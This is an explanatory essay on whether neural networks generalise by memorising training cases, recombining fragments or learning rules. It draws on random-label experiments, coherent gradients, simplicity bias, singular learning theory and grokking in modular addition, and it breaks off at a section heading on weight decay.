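# Whether neural networks generalise by memorising examples or by recombining learned fragments

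## What does it mean to memorise, to recombine or to learn a rule?

In machine learning, generalisation means performing correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. Neural networks generalise well enough to run translation services, photo search and chatbots, but researchers disagree about how. Some think a network stores its training cases and matches each new input to them. Others think it learns reusable fragments from many cases and recombines them. Still others hold that training finds general rules, because something in the procedure favours rules over case-by-case storage. The answer matters in practice because, as Freeborn (2026) points out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a network that predicts well only near its training data may fail badly in a new setting.

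### Weights, training and circuits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. This is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives the answer, for example a score for "cat" and a score for "not a cat".

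Training requires a set of examples with known answers, called the training set, and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. Researchers hold back other examples as a test set and usually measure generalisation by the network's accuracy on it. Test inputs are usually new examples of the same kind as the training data, but a harder test uses out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a different kind.

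A trained network's weights are a long list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers look for circuits, which are parts of the weights that each carry out one identifiable computation. A memorising circuit recognises particular training inputs and returns their stored outputs, while a general circuit computes the output from a regularity that many inputs share. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes an early finding in this research that one attention head (a component that selects which earlier words to draw on) in GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, focuses on rare words and plays a crucial role in memorisation.

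### One sum, four accounts

Addition modulo 7 works like a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. The count returns to 0 after 6, so 3 + 5 = 1. There are 49 such sums. Suppose a network trains on 40 of them, which don't include 3 + 5 or 5 + 3. It receives the numbers as seven arbitrary symbols and answers by picking one of the seven.

If the network is a lookup table, it has 40 entries and none for 3 + 5. It can only guess, so it will get about one in seven of the withheld sums right.

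A network can also answer new inputs by comparing them with stored examples. The standard method is kernel regression, which Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) use in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Its output is f(x) = Σ wᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the xᵢ are the training examples, K measures how similar each one is to the new input x, and wᵢ is a learned weight. Suppose the task is addition modulo 7, and the neighbours of 3 + 5 are the sums that share a number with it in the same place, such as 3 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 6 = 2. None of them has the correct answer, 1, because changing one of the two numbers always changes the result. A vote among these neighbours is therefore always wrong, which is worse than guessing. The vote would be right if K put 2 + 6 and 4 + 4 close to 3 + 5, but a similarity measure that groups pairs by their sum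 already contains the rule for addition. Deep networks learn their own internal representation of the inputs, so their outward behaviour alone may not show whether they are comparing examples or computing the answer from a rule.

Recombination gets to the answer in steps. The network has seen 4 + 1 = 5, 3 + 4 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1. It can replace the 5 by 4 + 1, add 3 and 4 to get 0, and add the remaining 1. No training example held all of this together. The account predicts success wherever the pieces were in the training data and failure where one is missing: withhold 0 + 1 as well and this route is closed, so the network needs another chain or gets the sum wrong. (The regrouping step is itself a small general rule, which is one reason to treat the accounts as points on a scale and not as separate boxes.)

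A general rule handles all 49 sums with one computation. For example, the network could turn each number into an angle, with one seventh of a circle per unit, and add the angles. The number 3 becomes about 154 degrees and 5 becomes about 257, which add up to 411. That is one full turn plus 51 degrees, the angle for 1. The network should get every withheld sum right, whichever ones were withheld, as long as the rest were enough to determine the rule.

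Freeborn proposes using compression to measure where a network falls on the scale from memorising to learning a rule. A hypothesis H about data D captures a real pattern only if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), where L is the length in bits of the shortest description. In other words, stating the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained must take fewer bits than listing the data. The answers in a table of sums modulo 7 take about 138 bits, so a rule saves little. Modulo 97, the answers to the 9,409 sums take about 62,000 bits, while the rule is barely longer. On this view, pure memorisation is the limit of zero compression. A single network can mix stored cases with real patterns. It can also move along the scale as it trains, as in grokking, where test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data.

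### Three definitions of memorisation

Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from what "memorise" means. Verbatim reproduction is the easiest thing to check in language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) calls a string extractable if the model produces it exactly when prompted with the words that came before it in the training data, always choosing the most likely next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

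A model can reproduce a training sequence exactly without having memorised it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of the prompt "The murder was committed by", which a model may well complete with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name. They compare how likely a continuation is after its own prompt with how likely it is after prompts drawn at random from the training data. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models they tested, 55 to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorised turned out, by this measure, to be merely common. That range should be treated with some caution because they validated the measure on natural text with only 50 phrases in a small model, where it correlated at 0.71 with the more rigorous counterfactual score.

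*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by comparing training text with similar text that the model cannot have trained on. OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training set. The rate for matched passages outside the training set was roughly a quarter of that, so about 24% of the apparent extractions are false positives. A count of verbatim copies can also miss text that the model has partly memorised. In tests with 50-token continuations from books, Llama 3.1 70B gave some training passages a probability far too low for anyone ever to sample them, but still higher than comparable unseen text could account for, which shows that those passages left a trace in the weights.

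The counterfactual definition asks what would have happened without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the score of a training example x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x.

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" estimates memorisation by training 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three text collections. Each model trained on a random quarter of the documents, so the same models could be used to score every document by comparing those that had trained on it with those that hadn't. A press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-options notice, one of many that differ only in the company name and the figures, scored 0.04.

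The two definitions give different results for the sum 3 + 5 = 1. If the sum is in the training set, a lookup table and a network that has learned addition will both reproduce it. If it is removed and both are retrained, the lookup table's chance of answering correctly falls from 1 to 1/7, a counterfactual score of about 0.86, while the network still answers correctly and scores 0. The counterfactual definition is therefore more useful for asking how networks generalise. However, it can miss memorised text that is duplicated. If a text occurs a thousand times, removing one copy changes little, so the score stays low even if the network has stored the text word for word. Calculating the score also takes a lot of computation, so work on large models uses estimates.

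In their survey *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) report "mosaic memory", which falls between stored text and computed answers. A language model can apparently assemble a memory from training sequences that only partly overlap. The result may look like recall of one document even though it came from several.

The remaining definition applies to labels that follow no rule. If someone assigns the labels by throwing dice, the other examples don't help predict any given label, so a network that gets the labels right must have stored them one by one. Researchers can therefore tell that the network memorised without training hundreds of models.

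### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this on a large scale in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". They then trained standard image networks on it, with the same settings as for the true labels and without the usual safeguards against overfitting (fitting accidental patterns in the training set).

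| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

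Random guessing would score 10% on the test set. The networks learned the random labels almost without error, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. They also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning of its settings.

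A short proof in the same paper shows why capacity is no obstacle. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any set of answers to n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that they fall at n separate points, and places one ReLU bend just before each point. Each bend affects only the points beyond it, so one can set the first bend to get the first answer right, the second to correct the second answer without disturbing the first, and so on. This amounts to building a lookup table. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiment, about 102,000 weights would be enough, and the networks in the table had more than ten times as many.

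Classical theory does not explain this result. It holds that if a family of functions is too restricted to fit arbitrary labels, then its success on real labels is evidence of a real pattern, which should carry over to new data. Farné and colleagues quote the maxim that "generalization begins where memorization ends". Rademacher complexity measures how well a family can fit arbitrary labels. It is the best agreement that any function in the family achieves with random labels of +1 or −1 on the training inputs, averaged over many random labellings. A value near 0 guarantees a small gap between training and test performance. Networks that fit random labels perfectly have a value of about 1, which gives no such guarantee, yet the same networks generalised when trained on the true labels.

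Zhang and colleagues also tested whether networks generalise because of the safeguards that engineers add in training, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. With weight decay and randomly cropped images, Inception scored 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test set; with neither, it still scored 85.75%. The safeguards mattered more on ImageNet, but even with weight decay and dropout, another standard safeguard, the network fitted about 91% of the random labels. Only AlexNet failed to fit random labels under weight decay. For the other networks, neither a lack of capacity nor these safeguards could explain why they generalised. As Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) put it in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, we could learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance.

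None of this proves that a network memorises when the labels are true, because the experiment measures only what networks can store. In the runs with partly corrupted labels, the networks still fitted every training label as the share of random labels rose, and test accuracy declined steadily instead of collapsing. This suggests that they learned the pattern that remained and also stored the exceptions.

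### "Jumped" and "went"

English verbs show the same mixture, and psychologists and linguists were arguing over it thirty years earlier. "Jump" becomes "jumped" by a rule that also covers verbs nobody has heard before, but no rule turns "go" into "went". *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes the wug test of 1958, in which children readily inflected invented words, which rote memory cannot explain.

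In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that produced both regular and irregular past tenses without explicit rules. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. By their estimate, the network ranked the right form first for only about 67% of verbs, and it made mistakes that children rarely make, such as "ated" for "ate". *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* cites evidence that speakers sometimes extend irregular patterns to similar-sounding invented verbs, turning "cleef" into "cleft", so the memory for irregular verbs must do more than look up stored forms.

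Kirov and Cotterell tried again with a modern network and 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular. It got 98.9% of unseen regular verbs right and 97.6% of the irregular ones it had trained on. It got only 28.6% of unseen irregular verbs right, and its errors there were all regularised forms like "throwed", as one would expect from a learner that knows the rule but has never met the exception. Among the few unseen irregulars it got right, "retold" joins a familiar prefix to a stored form, and "slung" follows the pattern of the similar verbs "fling" and "cling". One modest network thus produced behaviour that fits every point on the scale, from stored exceptions to a general rule. Kirov and Cotterell could not say whether it did so along one path or two, because they had no view of its internal computations.

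## Why would gradient training favour a general circuit over many memorised cases?

A network that can fit 50,000 random labels could also memorise 50,000 true ones and learn nothing else. Yet networks trained on true labels nearly always learn more than the labels themselves, and researchers explain this in several ways. Some attribute it to gradient descent, which changes the weights most where a change lowers the error most. Others argue that the network's design mostly determines what it will learn before training starts.

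### How often training reinforces each circuit

The most direct argument is that training strengthens a general circuit more often than a memorising one. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit when doing so lowers the error on the current example. A general circuit helps with every example its rule covers, so almost every training step strengthens it. A memorising circuit helps with only one example, so the others don't strengthen it. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks both. Updates for other examples also tend to overwrite a circuit's weights, just as a network trained on one task and then only on another usually loses its ability to do the first (catastrophic forgetting).

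A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a circuit fires on a fraction f of the training examples, and its strength s grows by g each time it fires. Each training step also removes a fraction d of its strength. The average change per step is gf − ds, which is zero when s = gf/d. Take 1,000 training examples, g = 1 and d = 0.01. The general circuit has f = 1 and settles at a strength of 100. Each memorising circuit has f = 1/1000 and settles at 0.1. Together, the 1,000 memorising circuits are strengthened as often as the general one, but only one of them fires on any given input, so the general circuit contributes 1,000 times as much to each answer.

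The calculation assumes that the push stays the same size, which isn't true. It shrinks with the error, and once the network answers an example correctly and with near certainty, that example hardly pushes any circuit. If the memorising circuits form first and fit the data perfectly, a half-built general circuit gets almost no support. Decay can break the deadlock, because it keeps weakening the stored answers and so keeps reopening a small error for the general circuit to fill. Without any decay or overwriting, the argument gives no reason for the stored answers to disappear. (A related idea, which researchers have tested on grokking, is that the general circuit produces confident answers with smaller weights.)

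"General" here also refers only to the number of training examples a circuit handles, which doesn't guarantee that it will work on new inputs. An attention head that detects either of two training inputs and returns the stored output for each gets twice the reinforcement of a head that stores one case, but it is just as useless on a third input. Explaining generalisation therefore requires a further premise, that at some point a circuit can handle more examples only by computing something they have in common. This can happen gradually. For example, ordinary addition without wrapping round gets 28 of the 49 sums modulo 7 right, including any of those 28 that were missing from the training set.

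### Gradients that add up

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, made a similar argument without assuming anything about circuits. The gradient that updates the weights is the sum of the gradients of the individual examples. In his smallest case there are two examples, a and b, and the network can improve on each in two equally good ways. One way helps only that example, while the other helps both. The sum is then

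g = g(a only) + 2 g(shared) + g(b only).

Training changes weights in proportion to the gradient, so when two examples are learned together, a weight change that helps both is twice as large as one that helps only one of them. With many examples, the shared changes keep adding up, while the changes specific to single examples point in unrelated directions and partly cancel.

Chatterjee argues that this helps with new inputs because it makes learning more stable. A learning procedure is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the result, and stable procedures generalise well. A direction that many examples support remains when any one of them is removed, while a direction that only one example supports is lost with it. The counterfactual definition of memorisation measures this dependence on a single example.

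*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) describes a model that multiplies six input numbers by six weights and adds up the results. In each of four training examples, two features equal the correct answer, +1 or −1. One is private to that example and the other is shared by all four. The model could fit the data perfectly by pure memorisation, with a weight of 1 on each private feature and 0 on the shared one. But if the weights start at zero, the gradient for the shared weight is always four times as large as for each private weight, so training ends with 0.8 on the shared weight and 0.2 on each private one. On a fifth example with a new private feature, the model outputs 0.8 times the correct answer. With n training examples, the shared weight would end at n/(n + 1), or 0.99 for 99 examples. If the shared feature is missing, the same procedure sets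 each private weight to 1, and the output on the fifth example is 0.

In this example, gradient descent fits what the cases have in common and fits the remainder case by case, so it needs no separate mode for memorising. A little memorisation remains even when a perfect rule is available.

To see whether real networks behave like this, Chatterjee and Zielinski measured coherence, α, which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the individual gradients. It is 1 if all m examples have the same gradient and 1/m if their gradients have nothing in common. The product mα is roughly the number of examples that an update for one example helps, including that example. It is 2.5 in the six-weight model. On 50,000 ImageNet examples, mα for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, peaked at about 40 and stayed around 20 during most of the learning. When they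 replaced the images with random noise, it usually stayed below 5.

AlexNet was an exception, with coherence reaching 40 even on noise, though the peak on real images was more than twice as high. The difference was clearer in individual layers, as the first layer's coherence on noise was close to 1. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore call the whole-network average "a blunt instrument". They also prove a bound on the gap between training and test loss that tightens as coherence rises, but describe it as extremely loose. Coherence has a strong effect on the bound only when α is near 1, and 20 helped examples out of 50,000 give an α of just 0.0004. They had already called the connection between aligned gradients and generalisation "complicated" in an earlier analysis, quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022).

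Better evidence comes from changing the training procedure. Chatterjee trained networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, after shuffling some of the labels. For each weight, he clipped the highest and lowest of the individual examples' gradients in every batch of 100, so that no single example could move the weight far. When he clipped at least two at each end, the network could no longer memorise the wrong labels, and training accuracy never rose above the share of labels that were still correct.

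Chatterjee and Zielinski trained networks on ImageNet by splitting each batch into three and updating the weights with the median of the three gradients instead of their average. They replaced half the training images with noise. Ordinary training fitted both the real images and the noise, while median training learned the real images well but not the noise. When all the images were noise, median training learned nothing. This is strong evidence that networks store arbitrary cases through gradient directions that few examples share. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training on real data, where using the median reduced the gap between training and test accuracy only from 47.15 to 43.34 percentage points.

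The argument also depends on which examples have similar gradients, which varies with the network. Chatterjee notes that an untrained network treats two images as similar if they differ in the brightness of some pixels, but not if one is a shifted copy of the other. Coherence can therefore only amplify the kinds of similarity that the network's design provides at the start.

### Simple functions before any training

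An untrained network with random weights still computes some function. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so some functions come up much more often than others. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that the common ones are simple. The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. On this view, most of the weights that fit the data compute simple functions, so gradient descent only has to find weights that fit and needs no special preference for rules.

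In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) tests this on Boolean functions, which take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. Seven inputs allow 128 possible cases and 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. If all were equally likely, a network that had learned half of the cases would do no better than chance on the rest. Mingard finds instead that the probability P(f) of drawing a function f at random is at most about 2^(−aK(f)), where K(f) is the function's complexity in bits and a is a constant. If a = 1, a function with a 20-bit description can have a probability of up to about one in a million, while a typical function with no pattern has a probability of about one in 10³⁸.

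The value of a matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to 2^((1−a)K). If a = 1, every level of complexity gets about the same share, and the training data can eliminate the functions that don't fit. If a = 0.9, the 100-bit functions together outweigh the 10-bit functions by a factor of 2⁹, or 512. Mingard lowered a by starting from weights with a larger spread, which moves the network into what he calls the chaotic regime, and the network then generalised poorly. Since only the starting weights changed, the experiment supports the idea that the initial bias causes the generalisation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Mingard and his colleagues, also covers this bias.

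The bias can also be too strong. Mingard finds that the probabilities of functions follow Zipf's law, so the most common function appears about 1,000 times as often as the thousandth most common. He shows that a flatter distribution guarantees some error on new inputs, while a network with a steeper one can't fit many of the functions it might need to learn.

The initial bias matters only if training doesn't override it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form of gradient descent, which calculates each update from a small random batch of examples. They repeatedly trained networks to zero training error and estimated how often training arrived at each function. They compared this with the function's Bayesian probability, which is the chance of getting it by drawing random weights until some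 fit the training set. The two probabilities correlated closely across several network types and datasets, and the same tiny fraction of functions had most of the probability in both cases. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias, the tendency to choose some solutions over others that fit equally well.

There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, a circuit that serves many examples is usually also simpler than the stored cases it replaces, so random sampling and gradient descent could favour the same functions for different reasons. Second, according to Mingard, SGD approximates Bayesian sampling in very wide networks, but the approximation fails when training substantially changes the network's internal features. Much of what large networks do well depends on features they learn in training.

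"Simple" here also means simple for the network. Mingard proves that a simplified, discrete kind of network corresponds exactly to logical expressions in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of conditions joined by "or". Functions with short lists are exponentially more likely, and the network can learn them. Weight decay improves generalisation by penalising the length of the list. People can state the parity rule, which checks whether an odd number of inputs are "yes", in one line, but with seven inputs its shortest list has 64 conditions, one for every case where the answer is "yes". For this network the rule is no shorter than a table of memorised cases, and the network generalises badly on parity.

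### The cheapest next improvement

Arguments from simplicity rest on comparing complete solutions, but gradient descent only follows whatever change lowers the error now. Some researchers therefore expect it to build a patchwork of shallow circuits, each of which was the easiest improvement available when it formed. They call this tendency the low-hanging fruit prior.

Suppose one solution consists of two circuits that each need the right values for 10 weights, and that either circuit lowers the error by itself. A second solution needs only 15 weights, which makes it simpler by the usual measure, but it does nothing until all 15 are right. If each weight has two possible values and the search is blind, finding the two small circuits one after the other takes up to 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 tries, while finding the second solution takes up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Gradient descent isn't a blind search, but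 it has the same difficulty with solutions that give no benefit until they are complete.

This view predicts that a network will learn two similarly easy ways to get the right answer, even when one would be enough. In a small experiment with images in which a handwritten digit and a background pattern each revealed the label, the network learned both at comparable rates. A network that learns several such pieces can still generalise, because each piece may work on many new inputs. This argument is the closest so far to the recombination account, but it concerns how the pieces form and gives little evidence on whether a network can combine them in new ways.

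Chatterjee and Zielinski also describe gradient descent as a greedy search, but they test a different idea, that training tries simple functions before more complex ones. If it did, the images a network learns early should be those that even a crude boundary between classes gets right, and a network that had learned to separate the difficult images should handle the easy ones too. They divided ImageNet images into those that ResNet-50 reliably learned early and those it learned late. A network trained on the late images got only 17% of the early ones right, compared with 71% for a network trained on other early images. This suggests that easy images are easy because they have a lot in common with one another. When the network trained on one image at a time, easy images took no fewer steps to fit than hard ones, which supports this explanation. The 17% could be partly due to unusual or mislabelled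 images, which may be common among those learned late.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, based on theorems by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is an attempt to derive a preference for simple solutions from the geometry of the weights. In most networks, some weights can be changed together without changing the function the network computes. These changes form valleys along which the loss is constant. A network with ten weights effectively has nine if it sits in a valley with one free direction, and eight where two such valleys cross. The learning coefficient λ measures this effective number on a continuous scale, and is lower where the weights have more freedom.

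The theory treats the network as a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each region of weights and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, the probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), where to a good approximation

F = nL + λ log n

and L is the loss per example at the region's best point. A region can thus make up for a slightly worse fit by having more freedom. For example, suppose region A has λ = 2 and region B has λ = 5, but B's loss is lower by 0.01. After 1,000 examples A's extra freedom is worth 3 × log 1,000, about 20.7, and its worse fit costs 10, so A is far more probable. After 10,000 examples the freedom is worth 27.6 and the fit costs 100, so B is. The theory therefore predicts sudden switches between solutions as data accumulate.

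*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that regions with low λ need not contain simple functions, so low λ alone doesn't explain why networks generalise. Its counterexample is a learning machine with 15 parameters that produces polynomials up to x⁴, with products of parameters as coefficients. Given the single data point (1, 1), the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit. The constant is simpler, but the parameters can be arranged so that x⁴ has more free directions and a lower λ. The theorems apply to this machine, yet it is biased towards x⁴. Skalse, a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, favours the explanation from random weights, that simple functions take up exponentially more of the weight space and SGD roughly samples from the weights that fit.

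Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, replied that there are two separate questions. The first is how a model with more weights than it needs can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and he agreed that the theory is far from answering that. He added that the theory does narrow the second question. In the theory, the expected error on new data is L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best solution and ν measures fluctuation, so researchers still have to explain why L₀, λ and ν are all low for real networks and real data. Skalse accepted this as a real contribution, and said that his criticism had been about exactly this second question.

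Other participants objected that the polynomial's free directions are the same everywhere, whereas a neural network's depend on the function it is computing. Take a ReLU network whose output is a line with several bends. If two neighbouring segments line up, the bend between them disappears from the output, and the network can move that hidden bend along the line without changing the output. The simpler function therefore has more free directions. Skalse agreed that his example is pathological and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he maintained that this is an extra assumption that the theorems don't prove.

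Skalse's alternative met a similar objection. Any parameter-function map that is easy to describe gives very complex functions a low probability. This is true even of ordinary polynomial fitting, which often generalises poorly, so a bias against complexity can't explain what is special about neural networks. They would also need fewer blind spots (simple functions that they almost never produce), and neither side had an explanation for that.

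### Where simplicity bias hurts

If simplicity bias comes from a network's design, changing the design should change the bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with a function they optimised for each dataset. They measured a trained network's complexity by moving in a straight line from one training input to another and adding up how much the output rose and fell along the way.

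Optimising the activation function made little difference on four standard image classification datasets. When the search started from the ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant already in wide use. Optimisation helped much more when the network had to give the class as a number on a scale instead of choosing from a list, and there the more accurate networks were also more complex. On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as credit records, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the optimised functions closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and such abrupt changes are hard to learn for a network with a strong simplicity bias.

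Another of their experiments used collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph. In the training set, both parts indicated the correct label. The standard network relied only on the digit. When the digit was random and only the photograph indicated the label, the network's accuracy was no better than chance (10%). This is shortcut learning, in which a network learns an easy cue that happens to work in training. A different activation function could shift the network towards the photograph, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit, the simpler cue.

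Simplicity bias can also delay the discovery of a rule. Modular addition is a short rule for a person, but its repeating pattern is complex for a ReLU network. On addition modulo 27, networks with an optimised activation function, which resembled a sine wave, learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the delay of grokking essentially disappeared. A single function optimised for 22 such tasks achieved an average score of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for the ReLU. Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from design choices and is not inevitable with SGD. They used small, simple networks to isolate the effect, so it is less clear how much carries over to large modern architectures, which may already weaken the bias in other ways.

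### Where the arguments make different predictions

Many observations fit all of these arguments, because the circuit that works for the most examples is often also the simplest. But the arguments make different predictions about duplicated examples, for example. If a training example occurs 1,000 times, the frequency argument predicts that the network will store it much more firmly, because the circuit specific to that example is strengthened 1,000 times as often. The coherent gradients argument predicts the same, since identical examples have identical gradients. If training only sampled from the functions that fit the data, copies would make no difference, because a function that fits an example once fits all its copies.

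In the collages, both the digit and the photograph predicted the label in every training image, so a circuit for either would be useful at every step. Frequency alone therefore can't explain why the network ignored the photograph. Simplicity bias can, and coherent gradients probably can too, since handwritten threes look much more alike than photographs of frogs. The low-hanging fruit view also fits if the digit is easier to learn, because once the network can recognise the digit, learning the photograph would reduce the error very little.

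The arguments also differ on whether the training procedure or the network's design matters more. The median experiment changed only the procedure, and ResNet-50 could no longer memorise noise. But the same change had a modest effect on the gap for real images, while changing only the activation function closed the gap with decision trees on tabular data. I wouldn't assign each argument its own domain from these two results, but they suggest that gradient descent has more influence over whether a network memorises arbitrary cases, and the design has more influence over which patterns are easy to learn.

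The sampling view, which treats training as a random draw from the weights that fit the data, has most trouble explaining timing. A random draw has no earlier or later stages, and if a short rule fits the data, a sampler biased towards simplicity should rarely produce a lookup table. One participant in the discussion of Skalse's post pointed out that networks that can learn modular addition still sometimes memorise, which is difficult to explain without a real difference between SGD and sampling. It is easier to explain by looking at individual gradient steps. Each stored answer lowers the error immediately, while a partly built addition circuit may not help at all. The network would then memorise first, and learn the rule later only if something keeps weakening the stored answers.

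## What happens inside small networks that switch from memorising to generalising?

In grokking, a network memorises its training answers first and learns the rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, after training a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 = 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions, and then had to fill in the rest of the table.

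The network got nearly all the training divisions right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the withheld divisions until about 100,000 steps, so a run stopped at 10,000 would have suggested that the network could only memorise. It got close to perfect on them only after nearly a million steps. Its test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the network needed about 25 to 30% of the table to generalise in a reasonable time. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data made the median time to generalise 40 to 50% longer, so removing five points would make it roughly five to eight times longer. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together,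 so there was no grokking. Of the changes Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most, cutting the data needed by more than half compared with most other settings. But on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

### How a network adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network has learned after grokking, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Its weights turned out to implement a version of the angle method described earlier for addition modulo 7:

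1. The network converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), its position on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. It combines the positions of a and b using two school identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This gives the position of the sum.
3. For each possible answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), again from sines and cosines. This is 1 if c is the correct answer and less than 1 otherwise.
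4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results to get a score, or logit, for each c.

The network needs several frequencies because one alone barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the top wrong answer, which scores 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, but all give the correct answer the highest score. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 in total and the top wrong answer about 2.6.

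Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the test loss fell by 70%, so the rest was only adding noise. When they removed the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of the sum, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability. The explanation also holds for most individual neurons, since 433 of the 512 in the hidden layer closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

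This circuit is a general rule, but it also resembles recombination. The network learns its position for 3 from every training sum that contains a 3, and its position for 5 from every sum that contains a 5. It can then combine the two positions to compute 3 + 5, which was not in its training data.

### The rule forms before test accuracy improves

The circuit behind the sudden jump in test accuracy grows slowly. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss in two new ways at earlier stages of training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the output, so this loss falls as the general circuit starts to work. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training data, which shows how well the network could still do from memorised answers alone.

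| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses barely change. But the excluded loss rises, which means the network's correct answers on the training set gradually depend less on memorisation and more on the rule. The two circuits work side by side, and the network still fails on new sums, presumably because the memorising circuit's outputs outweigh those of the general one. Test accuracy jumps only when weight decay removes the remaining stored answers.

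*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to find the circuit, and their measures can't predict when a network will grok.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

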